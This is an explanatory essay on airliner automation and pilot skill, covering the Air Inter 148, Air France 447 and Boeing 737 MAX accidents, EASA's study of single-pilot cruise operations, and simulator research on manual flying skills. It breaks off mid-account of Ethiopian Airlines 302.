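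The crash of Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, on the night of 20 January 1992 probably did involve a mistaken mode. The crew were approaching Strasbourg without a radio beam to guide their descent, so they had to set the descent themselves. The A320 had two modes for this, which shared a knob and a small display window. In one mode, the pilot set the angle of the flight path, and the window showed 3.3 degrees down as "-3.3". In the other, the pilot set the vertical speed, and the window showed 3,300 feet per minute down as "-33".

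The planned approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so the descent rate should have been

14,700 × 0.058 ≈ 850 feet per minute.

The A320 instead came down at about 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times as fast. About a minute later it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French investigators could not prove what the crew had done, but thought the pilots had most likely either been in the wrong mode or set the wrong value. Both pilots were new to the A320, and the airline had not fitted a ground-proximity warning system. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, making it harder to mistake for an angle.

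Neither of the two pilots in that cockpit noticed in time. A second pilot is therefore an imperfect check on the first, which matters when judging what an airline would lose by flying with only one.

### The proposal to leave one pilot alone

On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both present for take-off and landing. Two pilots could then cover some flights that now need three. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "extended minimum-crew operations" and treats it separately from single-pilot operations, with only one pilot on board.

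Airbus and Dassault applied to the agency between 2019 and 2022, and Travel Tomorrow reported that such flights could begin as early as 2027 or 2028. Airbus argued that its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. According to AviTrader (2023), EASA's Andrea Boiardi considered the Airbus A350, and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X, suitable because they exceeded the minimum safety standards for certification.

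Airlines want smaller crews on long flights, but this may not save them money. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, reviewed an airline's costs one by one and found that most would stay the same, while new equipment, procedures and training would add expense. They expected savings only if regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that this was planned.

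Pilots' unions suspect that the industry's aim is longer working hours. *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)*, a 2021 position paper from the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, describes the industry as seeking fewer pilots and longer duty periods at no cost. The association also asks why manufacturers don't install the new technology in two-pilot cockpits if it makes flying safer. It objects, among other things, that there is a risk of cyber-attack, that first officers would lose the years they spend learning beside a captain, and that emergencies are difficult to understand from a ground station.

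The paper also claims that a second pilot cuts the risk of a fatal accident from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. This comes from the "1 per cent rule" in aviation medicine. A pilot with a 1 per cent chance of incapacitation in a year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any given hour. The rule assumes that only a tenth of flying time is critical, and that if a pilot collapses then, the other fails to save the aircraft one time in 100. This gives

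1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident records from the 1980s, when 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot.

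Both arguments apply more strongly to flights with only one pilot on board than to the cruise proposal. Under that proposal, the autopilot is flying and a second pilot is asleep a few metres away, so the danger depends on how soon somebody notices that the pilot on duty has collapsed and how soon the second pilot is fit to take over.

### What the European study found

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study these questions. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then went through the events a crew might face, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and asked whether one pilot could handle each as safely as two.

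The larger experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), put nine crews through two emergencies each in an A350 simulator in Munich. The captain went to a briefing room or coffee bar, leaving a senior first officer to fly alone. The emergencies were a passenger who became steadily more ill on the way to Buenos Aires and the loss of one hydraulic system followed by another. When the first officer called for help, the captain came back within about two minutes, but the rules barred captains from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for the grogginess of waking.

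The first officers did much of the work well. All nine carried out the hydraulic-failure checklists alone, and most found the medical emergency manageable. Deciding where to land was harder. In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and four of those crews later chose a different airport. Zon and Roelen describe only one of the original choices as an error. Waiting could be worse, as when one first officer with a double hydraulic failure kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, despite the aircraft's warning to land as soon as possible.

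Three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failures at 8 or more, close to the top of the scale. One first officer, possibly one of these three, accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because this set off a second warning. Most captains could not go the full 15 minutes without helping. Several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder in an older, less automated Airbus.

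Niedermeier and Buch acknowledge that these results identify problems but don't show how common they are. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so there is nothing to compare the mistakes with. The captains had also been awake the whole time.

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) did let the resting pilot sleep. They planned to test ten crews twice each in an A320 simulator, but had trouble recruiting and tested only five crews, once each. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m., and from 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours and had the engine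 fire about 40 minutes after that.

The newly woken crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the others, but one of the three first officers did not feel fit to act, so his captain did everything alone. With so few crews, finding no measurable difference is weak evidence that waking up is harmless. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes.

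The captains were more tired and bored while alone than before or after, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. Some of this may have been due to the early start. No comparison crew stayed awake together over the same hours, so the effect of the early start can't be separated from the effect of being alone.

### Why the agency was not convinced

EASA published the results in June 2025 and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its five main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs.

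Pilots now detect a colleague's incapacitation largely because they sit next to each other. In an older simulator study, they took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had been subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no sensor that could match this. A computer can check for missing or illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may also have no inputs to make for long stretches of the cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might find the problem too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

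Fatigue makes this worse, because a pilot who falls asleep is also incapacitated. In the project's survey, airline pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The questionnaire did not define the term, and the answers probably include many cases of tiredness, so the figure is best read as a sign that pilots often see colleagues performing below their best.

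Sleep inertia matters most when the sleeper has no time to recover. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Even in slower emergencies, the pilot flying might have to manage alone for half an hour.

The researchers expected that computers could cross-check some predictable actions, but found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. Such a colleague can miss an error, as happened in the Strasbourg crash, but a lone pilot has nobody else who might catch it.

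The need to use the toilet is a more basic problem. The solo period in the experiments lasted up to two and a half hours, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet. If the lone pilot could not wait, the other pilot would have to take over just after waking up.

The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The agency therefore did not go as far as finding that flying alone in the cruise is unsafe. The international pilots' federation IFALPA nevertheless called the study a "clear validation" of its concerns, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The study supports the federation's list of problems but leaves open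 whether a better cockpit could solve them.

The subject was also politically delicate. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the project stayed off social media, and that EASA decided to keep it out of public conferences, as unions and professional associations took a growing interest in it.

### Where the plans stand

In January 2025, before the study had even ended, EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The agency's latest annual plan, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), introduces 12 new rulemaking tasks, none of them about reducing the crew. One would require better crew-alerting systems on large airliners that are already certified.

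Manufacturers have less reason to hurry without a rule to design for. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly to remain at the research stage for the coming years.

EASA has not ruled out the idea in the longer term. It envisages a "smart cockpit" that would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and detect incapacitation. But manufacturers would first have to show that the equipment improves safety on ordinary two-pilot flights. In 2021, the European Cockpit Association had wanted them to install it on those flights.

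## Air France 447 and the evidence on pilots' flying skills

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected a little over four minutes earlier, while the plane was cruising, and two co-pilots had taken manual control. The engines and flight controls worked until impact.

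The crash has become the usual example of deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. It fits that description less well than many accounts suggest, because part of what the pilots lacked was a skill they had never practised.

### Fly-by-wire and the stall

In older airliners, cables or rods ran from the pilot's controls to the machinery that moved the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. The A330 has five of these computers and a small sidestick beside each pilot. Pulling the stick back commands more lift relative to the aircraft's weight, and the computers move the surfaces to produce it. When the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft roughly holds its flight path.

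The computers can also refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft, such as one that would make it stall. A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift, but only up to a point. Beyond it, the air stops following the top of the wing, lift drops and drag rises steeply. This is a stall, and the way out of it is to lower the nose. Speed matters because

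lift = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, S is the area of the wing, and C is a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack until the stall. If an aircraft slows by 10 per cent and stays level, C has to rise by a factor of 1/0.9², or about 23 per cent, so the wing needs a larger angle.

Airbus calls the computers' usual set of rules "normal law". Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft short of the stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. They also limit how steeply the aircraft can pitch and bank.

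These protections depend on accurate airspeed readings. The computers compare three readings and use the middle one. If one reading differs too much from the others, they drop it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to "alternate law".

In the version of alternate law that Flight 447 entered, the stick moves the roll controls directly, so the pilot has to correct any roll himself. The aircraft responds in pitch much as before, but it has no stall protection. Instead, a synthetic voice calls out "stall" when the angle of attack gets too large. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators, puts the margin before this warning at about 1.5 degrees in the cruise, or some 40 knots.

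### From the disconnection to the sea

An airliner determines its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Its computers subtract the pressure of the surrounding air, and the speed is roughly proportional to the square root of the difference. If ice in the tube cuts the difference to a quarter, the indicated speed halves.

The A330 had three heated probes for the same reason that the Trident had three autopilot channels. But all three probes flew through the same ice crystals at nearly the same time, the kind of shared fault that had worried the designers of automatic landing. Airbus and Air France knew that this model of probe could ice up and had begun to replace it. Air France first fitted the new probes to an aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

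The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the probes iced up. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring, on the left, was 37 and had 6,547. The captain had implied that the less experienced man was in charge but had not said so in front of both pilots.

| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The aircraft rolls right, and the pilot flying moves his stick left and back |
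| 02:10:10 | 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 02:10:16 | 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot announces that they have lost the speeds, then starts reading out failure messages |
| 02:10:36 | 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 02:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and pulls the nose up |
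| About 02:11:06 | About 1 minute | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| About 02:11:42 | About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees |
| 02:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

At one point the aircraft was climbing at 7,000 feet per minute, which an airliner at that height can do only by giving up speed. If we ignore drag and thrust, the exchange follows

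v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the climb, g is gravity and h is the height gained. An A330 cruising at 35,000 feet moves through the air at about 237 metres per second. Climbing 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, would leave it with about 196, a loss of 17 per cent.

The actual loss was greater, partly because the engines were set below the power needed for level flight when the climb began. The indicated speed fell from about 275 knots to 185. By the lift formula, level flight at 185 knots requires a lift coefficient about 2.2 times as high as at 275 knots, which was more than the wing could produce.

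The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, so the original fault had cleared by the time the aircraft began to fall. When the long stall warning began, lowering the nose would still have saved the aircraft. The BEA thought that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew who understood what was happening might perhaps have recovered. The pilots had about a minute to prevent the stall and not much longer to recover from it, although the fall lasted more than three minutes.

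None of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. One reason may be that the stall warning could stop while the aircraft was still stalled. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stops. During the stall, the measured speeds repeatedly fell below that limit. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled back on the stick, and the warning stopped.

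### Skill, training, displays and surprise

The BEA described the pilot flying's first stick movements as abrupt and excessive. He was moving the stick nearly from stop to stop to control the roll. He hardly needed to do anything in pitch, because the aircraft would have stayed almost level by itself. The investigators found his first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain, since the faulty speeds had also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, but they could not explain why he kept pulling. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, but then went back to the failure messages.

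The investigators connected much of this to training. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had known the warning was coming. A simulator session a few months earlier had covered unreliable airspeed, but without the many messages they faced over the Atlantic. In the stall, the pilot flying used full power and a nose-up angle of about 12 degrees. The BEA thought he might have been remembering the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off, which uses similar settings but was wrong for this part of the flight.

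This complicates the deskilling claim, because the two men had not lost the skill of flying by hand at cruising altitude; they had never had much chance to learn it. The term may describe the occupation better than these two pilots, since airlines no longer expected anyone to fly by hand at that height. The BEA also cited an internal Air France review, which had found that some long-haul pilots, and some pilots trained from scratch for the airline, flew poorly. Long-haul pilots get little practice even at landing. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had made 16 landings in 368 hours of flight, and his colleague had made nine in 204 hours.

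The cockpit displays made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the screens listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

The flight director, a pair of green bars that shows the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When it returned just before the long stall warning, its bars directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack, and neither could easily see how the other was moving his stick. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and that warning.

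Surprise affected how the crew responded, and the BEA considered their initial shock normal for any pilots. In earlier incidents with iced probes, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant, and pilots had repeatedly failed to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Yet none of those aircraft had strayed dangerously from its path. Air France 447's long climb was therefore unusual, even though confusion after the autopilot disconnected was common.

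The BEA did not say how much each factor contributed, but it identified a flaw in the procedures' assumption that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On Flight 447 the pilots' confusion made them fly worse, and the aircraft's behaviour then confused them further.

### The criminal case

The BEA does not assign blame, but the criminal courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of manslaughter. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but it went to trial in 2022, and the court acquitted both companies in April 2023. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the court found that the companies had been careless and negligent and held them liable in civil law, but it found no certain causal link to the crash.

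The Paris appeal court reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026 and fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The court found that crews were not ready for stalls at high altitude, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*, which cites Le Monde. The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions.

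That goes further than the BEA, which had included the pilots' actions among the causes. But the two bodies were answering different questions, and a court can hold a company responsible for mistakes its pilots made because it had not trained them properly.

The conviction may not be final, because both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Boursorama's *Airbus se pourvoit en cassation après sa condamnation* reports that Airbus is appealing to France's highest court, arguing that the ruling contradicts the earlier decisions in its favour. That court reviews points of law and does not retry the facts.

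### Testing pilots without the automation

One accident cannot show whether airline pilots in general have become worse at flying. Researchers have tried to find out by putting working pilots in simulators and switching off the automation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment and flew into Memphis, an airport that few of them knew. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

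In the first part, the pilots followed a programmed route with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust, then by hand without the flight director. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

| Error | Autopilot on | By hand, with the flight director | By hand, without the flight director |
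|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speed while arriving | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Wrong height while arriving | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong speed while abandoning an approach | Not tested | 38% | 6% |

The differences during the arrival were not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in the last row, where pilots controlled their speed much worse with more automation than with less. Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots did not fully understand the automatic thrust when they used it without the autopilot. Overall, they judged that the pilots could still read the instruments and move the controls reasonably well, though these skills were somewhat rusty.

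The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer and its map. They all knew, or had once known, how to tune the old radio beacons, and 15 of the 16 reached the first one. But four never made a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, seven missed by a wide margin the point where they should have abandoned the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

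The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilot to them. In one, a blocked pitot system made every airspeed display wrong, much as on Flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed the problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. When the warning first sounded, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

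Most of the pilots immediately made the movement that might have saved Flight 447, but many struggled to fly the aircraft safely even after they had recognised the fault. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with confusing instrument readings did no better than the rest.

Casner and colleagues thought that the difference between the two kinds of skill might come from how pilots spend their time while the automation is working. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew without the flight director. Those whose thoughts wandered most also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors.

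The researchers suggested that pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. This is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because it tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier test of them to measure a decline against. The pilots who daydreamed in the simulator may simply be worse navigators. None of the pilots still practised with radio beacons, so the navigation test measured how well they used a method their airlines had largely abandoned. They would probably have caught some of the errors with a normal colleague in the other seat.

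Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found some evidence of decline in a classic experiment published in 1971. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their control of the aircraft but forgot many of the procedures.

Research from Munich found clearer signs that manual flying skills fade too. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who had flown an approach by hand in a simulator, without a flight director. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the radio beams less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flying school did.

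The two findings can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. The Munich researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the beam, which can reveal small losses of precision, whereas Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot could become less precise without making an error that Casner and colleagues would count. Long-haul pilots also tend to fly larger aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference in the Munich comparison.

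Other results point in a similar direction. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots' very recent flying experience was related to how they handled the controls. Michael Gillen, an American airline pilot, had 30 fellow pilots fly basic instrument manoeuvres without modern aids and found that, on average, they fell below the standard required for an airline pilot's licence.

Together, the studies support a limited version of the deskilling claim. Without recent practice, pilots fly less precisely, but they largely keep the basic ability to control the aircraft. Their ability to keep track of the flight and diagnose faults seems to decline more, although there is less evidence for this.

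### Practising by hand

In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. That September, a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots published a report on cockpit automation. The group found that pilots sometimes relied on the automation too much and had trouble flying by hand after it disconnected. It called for standards for keeping up manual flying skills, including opportunities to practise and tests.

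Regulators also changed what pilots practise in the simulator. A 2013 American rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, manual flying at low speed and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. The rule was a response less to Air France 447 than to the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, in which the captain also pulled back when the stall warning went off. European airlines had to introduce similar training from 2016. Older training had often stressed adding power and losing as little height as possible, but the newer guidance tells pilots to reduce the angle of attack first, even if the aircraft loses height.

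Pilots get less practice from flying by hand on ordinary flights than one might expect. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director. With the flight director on, the pilot moves the controls but follows bars on the display that show where the computer has worked out to steer. Casner and colleagues doubted that flying this way was enough to keep pilots' instrument-reading sharp. They thought cheap computer-based simulators might be good enough for practising navigation and diagnosis, because those skills don't depend on the feel of the aircraft.

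Pilots also cannot get much practice flying by hand at the altitude where Flight 447 got into trouble. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft often pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other, and the rules normally require the autopilot to hold the altitude. Pilots have to train for that part of the flight in a simulator, where they are hard to surprise. In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they regularly practised. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came the way they usually did in training, but less well and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly.

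Varying the exercises seems to help. In a 2018 study of 20 pilots, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that those who had trained with unpredictable scenarios coped better with a new problem than those who had trained with predictable ones. The study tested pilots in a simulator shortly after training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it prevents accidents, which are too rare for a study of that size to measure a change in their frequency.

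It is also unclear how widely airlines have followed the advice. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA published fuller guidance in 2022, telling airlines to treat manual flying as part of managing the flight path.

### The accident record

Flying became much safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torres calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a drop of about 39 times. If automation has made pilots less skilled, the harm has been small compared with the overall gains in safety.

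Automation deserves some of the credit. The protections that Flight 447 lost work on nearly every other flight, and the stalls they prevent don't make the news. In the mid-2010s Airbus reported that fly-by-wire aircraft with these protections had a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents about 75 per cent lower than the previous generation. Airbus sells such aircraft, so it has an interest in the comparison. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in their engines, warning systems and often the airlines that fly them, so the protections may not explain the whole gap.

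Much of the long decline in the accident rate came from changes that left the flying to the pilots. Jet engines failed less often than piston engines. From the mid-1970s, ground-proximity systems warned crews when they were in danger of hitting the ground, and later systems warned them about other aircraft. Airlines taught captains to listen to their first officers. Simulators let pilots practise for engine failures that would be too dangerous to practise in the air. Weather forecasts and air traffic control improved, and investigators used what they learned from accidents to help prevent others. Because these changes overlapped with the spread of automation, it is impossible to tell from the overall accident rate how much each contributed.

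The falling accident rate also cannot show that the loss of skill is harmless. If automation prevents many accidents, the rate can fall even as pilots become less able to deal with the few emergencies that remain. Better practice might have lowered the rate further.

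## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function its pilots had not been told about

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within a quarter of an hour of take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. The pilots of Air France 447, by contrast, got into trouble after the automation had stopped flying. Before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing had left MCAS out of both the manuals and the training for pilots.

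### Larger engines on an old design

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that burned about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack. That made the control column lighter to pull when it should have been getting heavier, so a pilot could more easily pull too far. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident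 Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, describes the purpose of MCAS as making the column heavier and reducing the tendency to pitch up, although people often call it an anti-stall system.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. If the two were similar enough, airlines would not have to send their 737 pilots to a simulator before they flew the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA accepted a short computer-based course instead.

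### One sensor and repeated commands

Two surfaces on the 737's tail control its pitch. The pilot moves the elevators by pushing or pulling the column. The elevators are hinged to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that pivots slowly to trim the aircraft, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. Pilots normally trim with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor, and MCAS used the same motor.

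MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. The MAX has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, but the flight control computer running MCAS used only the vane on its own side. If the angle passed a threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and moved it back once the angle had fallen. The pilot could interrupt this with the thumb switch. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS acted again.

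If a faulty vane kept giving a high reading, this cycle could continue for as long as the flaps stayed up. Pulling back on the column, which cuts off nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop it. Boeing had to disable that cut-off while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back.

At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation separately, so repeated activations could add up to more. The cockpit scale for the stabiliser runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17. The first accident aircraft had a setting of 5.4 shortly before it crashed. From that setting, two full activations would leave only 0.4 degrees of nose-down travel if the pilot did nothing.

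### Lion Air 610

The aircraft had had problems for several days. On 28 October 2018, after faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays, engineers in Bali replaced the left vane. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and they did not detect the error when they checked the installation. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the vane, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

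The next crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. At take-off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and did not stop. Once the flaps were up, the nose kept dropping. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut power to the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he restored power, the problem returned, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by turning a wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

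After landing, the captain reported a warning light and the disagreement between the instruments, but not the stick shaker, the trim problem or his use of the switches. The engineer therefore worked on the air-pressure system and released the aircraft. KNKT believed that an alert that the two vanes disagreed would probably have led the engineer to the fault. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this alert, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display that about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing had found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

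Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again as the nose lifted. About two minutes later the pilots retracted the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots re-extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off, but then retracted them again without recorded discussion. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet.

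Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then read it aloud. He also answered air traffic controllers, who gave the crew eight heading changes. The captain then asked him to fly, but didn't mention the trimming.

| Time after the first officer took control | What happened | Stabiliser setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Automatic nose-down trim for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
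| 14 seconds | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 21 seconds | MCAS trims down for about 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23 to 29 seconds | First officer trims up twice, for 5 seconds in all | 3.4 |
| 33 seconds | MCAS trims down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 42 seconds | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 49 seconds | MCAS trims down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |
| 52 seconds | First officer trims up for 2 seconds, with the aircraft falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute | Not given |
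| 60 seconds | The flight data recording ends | |

In that minute the automatic trim ran nose-down for at least 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. He pulled on the column with a force of up to 103 pounds. In certification tests, the rules allow no more than 75 pounds, even for a short pull with both hands.

KNKT criticised the crew's coordination and noted that the first officer's training records already mentioned difficulty handling the aircraft. It also found that the crew had no information about MCAS and no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. Molloy (2019) reported in *Lion Air Flight 610* that KNKT listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's design, the vane's repair and the incomplete report from the previous flight.

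### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive, warning MAX pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and that they should turn off the trim motor and leave it off. Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines a few days later. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

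Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one's, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down again, and he reversed that movement fully, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down.

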